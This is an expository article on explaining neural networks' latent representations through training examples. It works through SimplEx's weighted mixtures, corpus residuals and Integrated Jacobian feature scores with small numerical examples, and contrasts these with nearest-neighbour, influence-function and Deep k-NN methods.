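# Explaining latent representations by selecting training examples

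## What is explained, and what counts as an explanation by example

Explanation by example makes sense of a machine-learning model's output by pointing to known cases. A doctor who gets a risk score for a new patient might also see a few earlier patients whose records the model handles similarly, along with what happened to them. The approach belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make complicated models understandable to the people who depend on them. The field's most widely used tool is feature importance, a score for how much each part of an input (a pixel, a patient's age) contributes to a result. Such a score can show that age mattered a great deal but not why, as Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*. Examples at least let a person compare the prediction with other cases that they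 can look up and argue about.

The examples often explain an intermediate stage in computing the output. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer is the input's latent representation there, and the space containing these lists is the latent space.

### One patient record, followed through a network

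A small network from Crabbé and colleagues illustrates the stages well. They trained it on records from SEER, an American cancer programme, to predict whether a man with prostate cancer will die of the disease. Each record gives the patient's age, level of PSA (a blood protein that doctors use as a marker), number of other illnesses, treatment, tumour grade and stage, and two Gleason scores, which pathologists assign from the look of the tissue. The network's input is 26 numbers: three for age, PSA and other illnesses, and 23 that mark the category in each remaining field.

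The first layer forms weighted sums of the 26 numbers, using learned weights, and replaces negative results with zero, which produces 200 numbers. The second layer does the same to those 200 and produces 50, which are the latent representation that matters here. The last layer takes weighted sums of the 50 to produce a score for each of the two outcomes, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network was right for 85–86% of 6,300 patients held back from training, who were drawn from a sample balanced between the two outcomes. It is meant only as an illustration, because some of the Gleason entries do not follow the medical convention.

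The encoder g is the part of the network that turns the record x into the 50 numbers h = g(x). The last layer is a linear map l, so the scores are y = l(h) = Ah, where A is a table of weights with 2 rows and 50 columns. The whole network is f(x) = l(g(x)), with softmax applied at the end. Leaving softmax out of the analysis loses nothing, because the scores determine the probabilities.

Many networks have this form because designers usually end them with a linear layer. The earlier layers apply non-linear transformations, and the last layer computes weighted sums of the results. Large language models also end with a linear layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) expresses the score for a candidate next token (a word or piece of a word) as the product of h with that token's row of weights.

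Because the scores are a linear function of the latent representation, a mixture of latent representations, say 70% of one patient's and 30% of another's, produces the same mixture of the patients' scores. Mixing their raw records may not do so, since the encoder is not linear. Crabbé and colleagues' method, SimplEx, relies on the linearity of the scores when it rebuilds one patient's latent representation as a weighted mixture of other patients'.

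The latent representation also holds more information than the output, which reduces 50 numbers to 2. Adding to h any vector v for which Av = 0 leaves both scores unchanged, and such vectors span at least 48 of the 50 dimensions. Two men can therefore get the same predicted risk from quite different representations, one perhaps because of an advanced tumour and the other because of age and other illnesses. Identical representations, however, always give identical scores, and close ones give close scores, since a linear map can stretch a distance only by a bounded factor.

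The model may not use some of that extra content, however. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a latent representation, can show that the information is present even if the model never uses it. Ordinary distance in latent space has a similar problem, because it counts differences along directions that the last layer ignores as fully as differences that change the prediction.

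The 50 numbers also have no names. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) contrasts the input and output of a prostate-risk model, where a user knows what every axis stands for, with its latent space, where the axes correspond to nothing the user can name. Examples help because we can easily show which patients lie near a position in latent space, even when it is hard to say what that position means.

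### Three questions an example can answer

Examples can serve different purposes in explaining a prediction. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys several kinds, including counterfactuals (the closest examples that get a different prediction) and prototypes (examples typical of a class). Three questions matter most for latent representations.

One question is which known examples the model represents in nearly the same way as this input. The simplest measure of similarity is the distance ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ between two latent representations. Hanawa and colleagues' *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) gives the example that an image is a cat because similar images seen in the past were cats. This similarity depends on the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained encoders on the same handwritten digits for four different tasks, such as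 removing noise and filling in missing parts, and scored 1,000 training images by their closeness to each of 1,000 test images. Scores from different tasks correlated at only 0.06 to 0.12. The method gives a score of zero to every image outside the nearest few, which probably lowers the correlations, but the encoders clearly differed in which images they represented as similar.

Another question is about influence: which training examples made the model what it is? Here the definition involves an experiment. Remove training example n, train again, and compare the loss (the measure of error) on the test case before and after:

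change in loss = L(test case, model trained without n) − L(test case, original model)

If the loss rises when the model is retrained without an example, that example had been helping, and Crabbé and van der Schaar call it a proponent. If the loss falls, they call it an opponent. Retraining once for every example usually takes too much computation, so influence functions estimate the change in loss from the model's gradients, the rates at which the loss responds to small changes in the weights.

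The remaining question starts from a feature inside the network instead of from an input. For example, which patients give the seventeenth of the 50 numbers its highest values? Those patients illustrate what the feature responds to, and they need not be connected to any prediction that a doctor wants explained.

### When the nearest examples are not the influential ones

A small example shows how similarity differs from influence. The latent representation is a single number h, and the last layer predicts a risk of a × h, where a is fitted by least squares to ten training patients. Nine of them have h = 1 and died (outcome y = 1). The tenth has h = 3 and survived (y = 0). Least squares gives a = Σhy / Σh² = 9/18 = 0.5. A new patient with h = 1 therefore gets a predicted risk of 0.5, and he also dies.

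| Training patients | a | Predicted risk for the new patient | Change in his squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 9/18 | 0.50 | |
| Without one of the nine | 8/17 | 0.47 | +0.03 |
| Without the tenth | 9/9 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Without all nine | 0/9 | 0.00 | +0.75 |

A search for similar patients returns the nine, who match the new one exactly, and leaves out the tenth. Yet removing the tenth moves the prediction far more than removing any one of the nine, and moves it towards the truth. The nine do matter a great deal as a group. Each of them is dispensable because the other eight would do the same job. (A real network adds a complication, since removing an example also changes the encoder, and with it everyone's position in latent space.)

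Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) explains that training examples the model fits badly have more influence, so outliers can dominate. It also explains that removing an example changes the model less when the other training examples strongly constrain the same weights. In the image experiments of *RelatIF* (2020), influence functions picked the same badly fitted training image as the most influential for several different test images. That may well have been the right answer about influence, but it would puzzle anyone who wanted to know about one particular test image.

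The two questions are still related. For each of 500 test cases, *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) removed the training examples nearest to it in the last hidden layer and retrained the network from scratch. Losses and predicted labels changed, but removing more neighbours did not reliably change the loss more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearness measures influence.

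The most direct comparison for language models is *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which tested 12 methods of scoring training documents on seven models and five tasks. Gradient-based methods, which aim to measure influence, agreed poorly with methods that measure similarity between the model's internal states. The level of agreement depended on the task and hardly at all on the model. Gradient scores only estimate what retraining would show, so some of the disagreement may be estimation error. Schoenegger and Roth also suspect that the two kinds of method often agree on which of two documents matters more, even where their full rankings differ. That would explain why similarity scores, which take less compute, have worked as substitutes in some applications.

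*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) draws a related distinction between texts that state a fact and texts that most affect whether a model predicts it. The two sets overlapped more as models grew and saw more data. Even in the largest model tested, though, texts that stated the fact changed the prediction much less than texts picked by an influence method. Madsen and colleagues apply this distinction to their own system, Steerling-8B, which retrieves training data that the model represents similarly to its output. They explicitly make no claim about influence.

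### Cases built in, and cases added afterwards

Some models use stored cases to make predictions. The simplest is the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which finds the k stored cases closest to a new one and assigns it their most common label. Some neural networks learn prototypes and base each output on how well the input matches them. Users of these models can see the cases used to make each prediction. Post hoc methods, such as SimplEx, instead explain a network that has already been trained. They select examples with a separate procedure that does not affect the network's output.

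Crabbé and colleagues prefer to add explanations to a trained model, because building cases into the model restricts the choice of architecture and, they say, models that are interpretable by design are often less accurate. Madsen and colleagues reply, in effect, that ordinary training does not require a network to have the structure that would make a later explanation valid, so that structure may be missing. They also question the loss of accuracy. Steerling-8B, which routes its predictions through human-readable concepts, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power. However, that result is for a model built on concepts, and it applies only loosely to models built on stored cases.

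The same division applies to systems that make decisions. A policy is a rule that maps what the system has observed so far to an action, such as a patient's next treatment. An offline dataset is a record of past observations, actions and outcomes. A policy can learn from it without new trials, which is essential where experimenting on patients would be dangerous. The Accountable Offline Controller, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, has its cases built in because it chooses each action by weighing recorded actions.

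Both approaches draw on case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence. A case-based system retrieves the stored case most like the new one, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains the result. Explanation by example mainly borrows the retrieval step. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) date the first combinations of case-based systems and neural networks to 1989, and the first used to explain a network to 1999, when two groups developed the idea independently. A Korean group measured how much a network's predictions changed when one input field was set to zero, and used the results as weights in a search for similar cases. In the United States, Caruana and colleagues worked with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, and used the latent distance described above to find the patients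 whose hidden-layer values were closest to a new patient's. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits them with the method and compares it to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment.

Keane and Kenny call such pairings twin-systems. A network makes the prediction, and a separate case-based system, which uses the same data and is guided by what the network has learned, explains it. They checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that fitted the definition, describing 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped anyone understand the model, which is weak support for the common claim that examples suit the way people naturally reason.

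### Faithful or merely convincing

A well-chosen earlier patient can look persuasive even if he has nothing to do with the network's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Researchers often confuse the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation.

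They therefore argue that neither human approval nor better performance by a system's users can test whether an explanation is faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The tool would help users because the nicer-looking explanations would show them when the model was right, even though none of the highlights would be faithful. They also argue that the faithfulness of built-in explanations needs to be verified. Researchers once treated attention weights, which some networks use to combine parts of an input, as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

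People can also misread a correctly retrieved example. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may conclude that colour makes them alike when the model responded to their shape.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, because explanations simplify, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree. Madsen and colleagues offer a stricter definition, under which an explanation's scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the intervention must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. No single measure has become standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and may disagree. For explanations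 by example, the choice of test depends first on the question being asked. A list of the nearest patients can be faithful about similarity but badly wrong about influence, as a list of the nine patients with h = 1 would be.

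## Rebuilding a representation as a weighted mixture of examples

A list of the nearest patients does not show how much each one should count or whether together they account for the new case. SimplEx, a method by Crabbé and colleagues, finds the weighted mixture of examples that comes closest to the new input's latent representation. The weights show how much each example counts, and the remaining distance shows how much of the representation the mixture fails to capture. A second calculation identifies which features of each chosen example, such as a patient's age or PSA, account for its position in latent space.

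The examples come from a corpus that the user chooses. It is often a sample of the training set, but a doctor could use patients she has treated. SimplEx finds the weights without using labels for the corpus examples. It does need the examples' latent representations, so it cannot explain a model that gives users only its outputs.

### Why the mixing happens in latent space

SimplEx assumes that the network has the form f(x) = l(g(x)), as the prostate network does, and this determines where mixing makes sense.

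Most of the 26 numbers in a patient's record mark categories, so mixing the inputs directly, such as 70% of a stage 1 patient and 30% of a stage 3 patient, makes a record that no patient could have. Even when the inputs are ordinary quantities, the weights that describe an input as a mixture of examples may not describe its output as a mixture of their outputs. Suppose an encoder turns two input features into two latent values, g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁), and a last layer adds them, l(h) = h₁ + h₂. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) produce the outputs 2 and 0, which average to 1, but an equal mixture of the inputs is (1, 1), which produces the output 2.

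Latent space avoids the problem because only a linear step follows it. Write hᶜ = g(xᶜ) for the latent representation of corpus example c, and wᶜ for its weight. If h = Σ wᶜhᶜ, then

l(h) = l(Σ wᶜhᶜ) = Σ wᶜ l(hᶜ)

and the same weights rebuild both the representation and the scores. Many last layers also add a constant to each score. That does no harm, because the weights sum to one and the mixture therefore contains the constant exactly once.

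The identity holds for scores but not for probabilities, because the softmax that converts scores to probabilities is not linear. With two outcomes, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose one patient has a gap of 0, which gives a probability of 50%, and another has a gap of 4, which gives 98%. An equal mixture of the two has a gap of 2, which gives 88%, while the average of their probabilities is 74%. Averaging the chosen patients' predicted risks with SimplEx's weights therefore does not generally give the new patient's predicted risk.

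### The corpus hull and what lies outside it

Some latent representations are not mixtures of the corpus. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and the set of all points that such weights can produce is the corpus hull:

CH = { Σ wᶜhᶜ : wᶜ ≥ 0 for every c, and Σ wᶜ = 1 }

With three examples in two dimensions, the hull is the triangle with the examples at its corners, including everything inside. With more examples, it is the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose.

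If h lies outside the hull, SimplEx uses the nearest point inside it, ĥ, and the remaining distance is the corpus residual:

r(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖ = the smallest value of ‖h − Σ wᶜhᶜ‖ over all permitted weights

Suppose the corpus has three examples with latent representations (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the last layer again adds the two values. A new input has the representation (1, 2). Only the second example has a non-zero first value, so its weight must be 1/4 = 0.25. Only the third has a non-zero second value, so its weight must be 2/4 = 0.5. The first example gets the remaining 0.25. This mixture rebuilds (1, 2) exactly, so the residual is zero. The model's outputs for the three examples are 0, 4 and 4, and mixing them with the same weights gives 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which matches its output for the new input, 1 + 2 = 3.

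Another input is represented at (3, 3), beyond the sloping side of the triangle. The nearest point of the hull is (2, 2), an equal mixture of the second and third examples. The residual is √2, or about 1.41. The mixture gives an output of 4, but the model gives 6.

The residual is informative because negative weights are not allowed. If they were, 51 patients with affinely independent representations could rebuild any point in a 50-dimensional space exactly, however unlike them it was, so the residual would always be zero. It is also unclear how a doctor would interpret a patient with a weight of minus 40%.

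### How large the error in the output can be

A user who sees a residual of 1.41 will want to know how wrong the rebuilt prediction might be. The appendix that Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) published as *Supplementary Material* gives an upper limit. It uses the operator norm of l, written ‖l‖, which is the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch the length of any vector. The proof takes one line:

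‖l(ĥ) − l(h)‖ = ‖l(ĥ − h)‖ ≤ ‖l‖ × ‖ĥ − h‖ = ‖l‖ × r(h)

The first step holds because l is linear, the second by the definition of the operator norm, and the third by the definition of the residual. For a trained network, ‖l‖ is a fixed number that can be computed once from the last layer's weights. If ‖l‖ were 3, a residual of 0.1 would mean the vector of scores was off by at most 0.3.

In the small example, the last layer l maps the vector (1, 1), which has length √2, to 2. It stretches no vector by a larger factor, so ‖l‖ = √2. For the input at (3, 3), the missing piece is (1, 1), so the bound is √2 × √2 = 2. The actual error is 6 − 4 = 2, so the bound is exact, because the missing piece points in the direction that l stretches most.

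For an input at (5, −1), the nearest point of the hull is the corner (4, 0), and the residual is again √2. But the model's output is 5 − 1 = 4, the same as at the corner, so the error is zero. The difference between the two points, (1, −1), lies in a direction that has no effect on the last layer's output. A small residual therefore guarantees a small error in the scores, but a large residual may come with a large error or none. A large residual is still a reason for caution, because it means that no mixture of the corpus can closely match the input's representation. Crabbé and colleagues used the residual to pick out British patients from a mixed group when the corpus was American.

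### Finding the weights

In two dimensions a ruler would do. With 50 latent values and a corpus of 100 or 1,000 examples, SimplEx searches for the weights numerically. It gives each corpus example a pre-weight w̃ᶜ, which can be any number, and converts the pre-weights with softmax:

wᶜ = exp(w̃ᶜ) / Σ exp(w̃ᵏ), where the sum runs over the whole corpus

Softmax produces positive numbers that sum to one, so both conditions on the weights hold automatically. The search then goes as follows.

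1. Set every pre-weight to zero, which gives every corpus example the same weight.
2. Compute the mixture Σ wᶜhᶜ and its squared distance from h.
3. Adjust the pre-weights to reduce that distance, using Adam, a standard optimiser that follows the gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the weights and the residual.

For the input at (1, 2), the search starts with weights of one third each, which give a mixture of (1.33, 1.33) at a squared distance of 0.56 from the target. The gradient raises the third pre-weight and lowers the other two. The third example should have twice the weight of each of the others, so the search has finished when its pre-weight is about 0.69 above theirs, since exp(0.69) is about 2.

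The squared distance is a convex function of the weights, so it has no false minima. The softmax makes it non-convex in the pre-weights but adds no false minimum at any finite setting of them. The gradient for w̃ᶜ is wᶜ times the difference between the gradient for wᶜ and the weighted average of the gradients for all the weights. Softmax keeps every wᶜ above zero, so the gradients for the pre-weights are all zero only where the gradients for the weights are all equal. For a convex problem with these constraints, that is the true minimum.

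Shrinking an example's weight to nearly zero can take thousands of steps. Crabbé and colleagues use Adam's default learning rate of 0.001, which moves a pre-weight by at most about 0.001 per step. For one example's weight to be 20,000 times smaller than another's, their pre-weights must differ by about 10, which takes about 5,000 steps even if the two move apart at full speed. A search that stops early will leave some weight on examples that the best mixture would not use.

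#### Keeping only K examples

Softmax gives every example in the corpus a nonzero weight, but a doctor can't study 100 patients. To limit the explanation to K examples, Crabbé and colleagues add a penalty to the squared distance. As printed in the appendix, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the C − K lowest pre-weights, where C is the size of the corpus.

That formula can't do what the text around it describes. An example with a pre-weight of zero still gets a positive weight, because exp(0) = 1. With 100 examples and K = 5, every pre-weight is zero at the start of the search, so the printed penalty is already at its minimum, yet all 100 examples count equally. Removing an example means pushing its pre-weight far below the others, but the absolute value penalizes large negative pre-weights. The five unpenalized examples could still dominate if their pre-weights rose high enough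 (to about 7.5 each for a joint share of 99%), but the penalty does not push them up.

The paper describes the penalty as making the smallest *weights* vanish, so it was probably meant to act on the values after softmax. It works in that form because the lowest C − K weights add up to the share of the mixture outside the top K. This share is 0.95 at the start of the search and approaches zero only as K examples come to make up the whole mixture. However, the sum of the smallest weights is not a convex function, so the search may settle on a good set of K examples rather than the best one.

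The penalty is optional in practice. The demonstration in Crabbé's instructions for the released code sets the penalty's multiplier to zero and lists the corpus examples in decreasing order of weight, so a reader can stop when the weights become negligible. The weight-fitting function in lfxai, his later software library, takes only the representations and a number of steps (1,000 by default), with no setting for K.

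### When several sets of weights fit equally well

The nearest point of the hull is always unique, but more than one set of weights may produce it. Whether the weights are unique matters more to readers of the explanation, because they see the weights but not the point.

Add a fourth example to the small corpus, at (2, 2), halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The input at (1, 2) now has at least two exact explanations:

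| Latent representation of corpus example | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (4, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.5 |

Both sets give the point (1, 2), the output 3 and a residual of zero. The patient at (4, 0) accounts for a quarter of the prediction in one explanation and is absent from the other. Every blend of the two sets is also exact. The residual therefore can't be used to choose between them, and the set that the search returns depends on where it starts and when it stops.

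The weights are not unique because the fourth example is itself a mixture of two others. Crabbé and colleagues show that weights are unique when the corpus is affinely independent, meaning that no example's representation is a combination of the others' with coefficients that sum to one, even when negative coefficients are allowed. Equivalently, Σ λᶜhᶜ = 0 and Σ λᶜ = 0 both hold only when every λᶜ is zero.

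To see why this is enough, suppose that two different sets of weights, w and v, produce the same point. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives Σ (wᶜ − vᶜ)hᶜ = 0. The differences wᶜ − vᶜ sum to 1 − 1 = 0 but are not all zero, which affine independence rules out.

An affinely independent corpus can contain at most d + 1 examples, where d is the dimension of the latent space. If one of the C representations is subtracted from the rest, the C − 1 differences must be linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors. For the prostate network, which has 50 latent values, the limit is 51 patients. Crabbé and colleagues suggest building such a corpus one example at a time, checking that each new one is not a combination of those already in it.

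Their experiments used 100 patients and 1,000 images, each with 50 latent values, so the condition failed in both. Some explanations can still be unambiguous, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a corner of the hull has only one set of weights as long as no other example shares its position. But nearly redundant examples cause much the same problem as exactly redundant ones. If two patients have almost identical representations, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the distance, so small details of the search determine which patient the doctor sees.

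The same freedom lets us reduce the number of examples. Whenever more than d + 1 examples have positive weight, there are numbers λᶜ, not all zero, that can be added to the weights without changing the mixture. We can add increasing multiples of them until some weight reaches zero, which removes an example without moving the point. Repeating this step leaves at most d + 1 examples, a result known as Carathéodory's theorem. An exact explanation of the prostate network therefore never needs more than 51 patients, however large the corpus is. Whether five could be enough has to be tested by experiment.

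### How close the mixtures come

Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on the prostate network, with a corpus of 100 patients, and on a network that classified MNIST images (small pictures of handwritten digits), with a corpus of 1,000 images. They drew each corpus at random from the training set and used it to explain examples from the test set, allowing K corpus examples in each mixture and varying K. They ran the procedure ten times, with a newly trained network and a new corpus each time.

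The measure was R², which compares the method's errors with those of a dummy that always answers with the average:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

Here both sums run over the test examples, and h̄ is their average latent representation. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for the dummy, and negative for anything worse than the dummy. A second R² uses the scores in place of the latent representations to measure how well the mixture rebuilds the output.

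The comparison used two simpler methods, which both find the K corpus examples nearest to the test example in latent space and average their representations. One gives these neighbours equal weight, and the other weights them in inverse proportion to their distance from the test example.

SimplEx reached an R² close to 1 on both networks, for the latent representation as well as the output. Its accuracy rose with K and levelled off at about K = 5. The neighbour methods improved up to a small K and then got steadily worse, because they must give each additional neighbour some weight even if it doesn't help. SimplEx can give an unhelpful example almost no weight, so a large K doesn't make it less accurate. Its results also varied less from run to run, especially for the prostate network, where the corpus was smaller.

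Part of SimplEx's advantage over the neighbour methods was guaranteed. SimplEx searches for the mixture of K corpus examples closest to the target in latent space, and an average of K neighbours is one such mixture. As long as the search works, SimplEx's latent distance cannot be larger than that of the neighbour methods at any K. Its smaller distance therefore shows little beyond the fact that the optimiser works.

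The other findings could have turned out differently. The lead on output was not guaranteed, because the mixture closest in latent space need not have the closest output; the input at (5, −1) illustrates the converse. The high R² at K = 5 was not guaranteed either. Five examples span at most four dimensions, so if the representations were spread evenly through all 50, mixtures of five out of 100 patients could hardly come near most new ones. The prostate network evidently uses its latent space much less fully. The output was generally easier to rebuild than the representation, which makes sense because the last layer discards errors in many directions.

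Both tasks are easy, and the MNIST network was unusual. Crabbé and colleagues trained it with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because they also wanted to compare SimplEx with representer points, a way of scoring examples that requires this penalty. The network classified 94–96% of test images correctly, compared with over 99% for the same design without weight decay. Strong weight decay may also make a network's representations simpler, and so easier to rebuild from a few examples.

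### From examples to their features

If SimplEx gives one earlier patient a weight of 0.6, the doctor may still wonder how that patient resembles hers. Both might have advanced tumours, or they might only be the same age. Crabbé and colleagues therefore use a quantity they call the Integrated Jacobian to trace each chosen example's contribution back to its input features.

The calculation needs a baseline, a reference input x⁰ with latent representation h⁰ = g(x⁰). Assume for the moment that the mixture is exact. Because the weights sum to one, the shift from the baseline to the test example splits into one part for each corpus example:

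h − h⁰ = Σ wᶜ(hᶜ − h⁰)

It remains to divide each part, hᶜ − h⁰, among the features of example c. Imagine changing the baseline input gradually into the corpus example along a straight line, x⁰ + t(xᶜ − x⁰), as t runs from 0 to 1. The encoder turns this line into a curve from h⁰ to hᶜ. Over a tiny step δt, feature i changes by (xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰)δt, and this moves the representation by that amount times ∂g/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the latent values respond to feature i. Adding up the steps gives the Integrated Jacobian:

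jᵢᶜ = (xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂xᵢ) dt, with the derivative taken at each point along the line

It is a vector in latent space, the part of the example's shift that comes from feature i. (The encoder must be differentiable almost everywhere, which holds for ordinary networks.)

The encoder g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁) is a convenient test. The line from the baseline (0, 0) to the corpus example (2, 3) is (2t, 3t), with t going from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is (x₂, 1) = (3t, 1), which integrates to (1.5, 1). Multiplying by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives (3, 2). The derivative with respect to x₂ is (x₁, 0) = (2t, 0), which integrates to (1, 0), and multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 3, gives (3, 0). The two vectors sum to (6, 2), which equals g(2, 3).

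They always add up in this way. By the chain rule, the sum over features of (xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰) × ∂g/∂xᵢ is the speed at which the representation moves along its curve. The integral of that speed from t = 0 to t = 1 is the total movement, hᶜ − h⁰. Weighting by wᶜ and summing over the corpus then gives

Σ wᶜ jᵢᶜ = h − h⁰, summed over all examples and all features

#### Turning vectors into scores

A vector of 50 numbers for every feature of every patient would explain nothing. Crabbé and colleagues reduce each vector to one number by projecting it onto the overall shift:

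pᵢᶜ = ⟨h − h⁰, jᵢᶜ⟩ / ⟨h − h⁰, h − h⁰⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A positive value means the feature moves the representation towards the test example, and a negative value means it moves the representation away. If the value is zero, any movement is perpendicular to h − h⁰. Projecting both sides of the previous equation gives Σ wᶜpᵢᶜ = 1, because the projection of h − h⁰ onto itself is 1. Each product wᶜpᵢᶜ is thus a share of the whole, though some shares may be negative.

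We can see all three cases by adding a second corpus example, (2, −1), and explaining the test input (2, 2). The test input's latent representation is (4, 2), which equals 0.75 × (6, 2) + 0.25 × (−2, 2).

| Corpus example | Weight | Feature | Integrated Jacobian | Projection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0.75 | x₁ = 2 | (3, 2) | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| (2, 3) | 0.75 | x₂ = 3 | (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
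| (2, −1) | 0.25 | x₁ = 2 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.25 | x₂ = −1 | (−1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.05 |

The shares sum to 1. Both examples have x₁ = 2, but x₁ has the largest share in one and none in the other, because the encoder multiplies it by x₂, which makes its effect depend on the value of x₂.

These results assume an exact mixture. When the residual is not zero, the vectors add up to ĥ − h⁰ and the shares no longer sum to 1. If the baseline's representation is (0, 0), the shares for the earlier input at (3, 3), rebuilt as (2, 2), would sum to 12/18, or about 0.67. The feature scores then describe the mixture accurately but the test example less accurately.

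The Integrated Jacobian generalises Integrated Gradients, an established feature-importance method that follows the same kind of line but tracks the model's output. Applying l to jᵢᶜ gives the Integrated Gradients score. For the example (2, 3), the scores are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 0 = 3, which sum to the output of 8. The Integrated Jacobian cannot be recovered from these scores, because a feature that shifts the representation by (1, −1) scores zero, the same as a feature that does not shift it at all.

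In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Crabbé and colleagues evaluated the derivative at 200 evenly spaced points and found that using more hardly improved the precision. With 200 points, the vector (3, 2) from the example comes out as (3.015, 2). The projection also saves computation because it depends on the encoder only through one number, the inner product of g(x) with the shift h − h⁰. The computer therefore needs the gradient of only that number, not of all 50 latent values.

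*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues) measures how much more similar an input's representation is to those of a reference corpus than to those of a second set of examples, called the foil. It then uses existing feature-importance methods to find which parts of the input are responsible. SimplEx instead scores the features of the corpus examples.

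### Choosing the baseline

Every feature score is relative to the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores completely. If the baseline in the small example were (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), the feature x₁ would have the same value in the baseline and in the corpus example (2, 3). Its contribution would fall from (3, 2) to zero, and x₂ would receive the whole shift of (6, 0). Both sets of scores are correct, but the first measures the difference from an input of zeros and the second measures the difference from an input that already has x₁ = 2.

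Where possible, Crabbé and colleagues choose a baseline that contains no information, such as a completely black image for MNIST. A patient with no information makes little sense, so for the prostate data they use the average of the training set. The scores then show how a patient's differences from that average contribute to the match. The average patient is a slightly odd reference, because he has a fraction of every tumour stage and treatment.

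When the baseline is a black image, only lit pixels in a corpus image can receive a score. A black pixel does not differ from the baseline, so the formula multiplies its derivative by zero. The gap on the left of a handwritten 3 therefore receives no score, even though it is much of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

### Blacking out the highest-scoring pixels

Crabbé and colleagues checked the feature scores by deleting the high-scoring pixels. If those pixels allow the corpus to rebuild a test image's representation, the reconstruction should get worse without them.

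They used 500 MNIST images as the corpus and 100 as test images. For each test image they computed the corpus residual, then found the n highest-scoring pixels in every corpus image and turned them black. They encoded the altered images, solved for the best mixture again and measured how much the residual had grown. They repeated the test for several values of n and with pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients.

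When n was small, blacking out the pixels chosen by SimplEx's scores increased the residual much more than blacking out those chosen by the other method. With larger n, the two methods became equivalent, as expected once both have removed most of the strokes.

The result supports the scores for their intended purpose, but the comparison favoured SimplEx. Its projections depend on where the test image lies in latent space, so it can pick different pixels in the same corpus image for different test images. Integrated Gradients measures a pixel's effect on the output, which does not depend on the test image's position, so it could be expected to damage the latent reconstruction less. Digits with holes in their strokes are also unlike anything in the training set, so some of the growth in the residual may come from the encoder's response to strange images rather than from the loss of those particular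 pixels.

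## Other rules for picking the examples: neighbours, representer points and influence

SimplEx chooses examples by how well a mixture of them reconstructs a latent representation. Other methods rank examples by how close they are to that representation, by how much they contribute to the last layer's weights, or by how much they changed the model's error. Because these quantities differ, two methods can choose entirely different examples for the same patient and both be correct.

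### Neighbours at every layer

A plain nearest-neighbour search uses one layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searches every layer and checks whether the neighbours' labels agree. The method needs a trained network, its labelled training set, and a smaller labelled calibration set held out from training.

1. Run the input through the network and record its representation at each layer.
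2. At each layer, find the k training examples whose representations make the smallest angle with the input's, and note their labels.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. Find the share of calibration examples whose own count, taken for their true label, is at least as high. This share is the label's p-value.

The label with the largest p-value becomes the prediction. Its p-value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is the confidence.

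Suppose we apply this to the two hidden layers of the prostate network with k = 5. In the first layer, three of a new patient's neighbours died and two survived. In the second, all five died. The count against "died" is 2, and the count against "survived" is 3 + 5 = 8. If 30 of 100 calibration patients had a count of 2 or more, and one had a count of 8 or more, the p-value is 0.30 for "died" and 0.01 for "survived". The method predicts death with a confidence of 0.99 and a credibility of 0.30.

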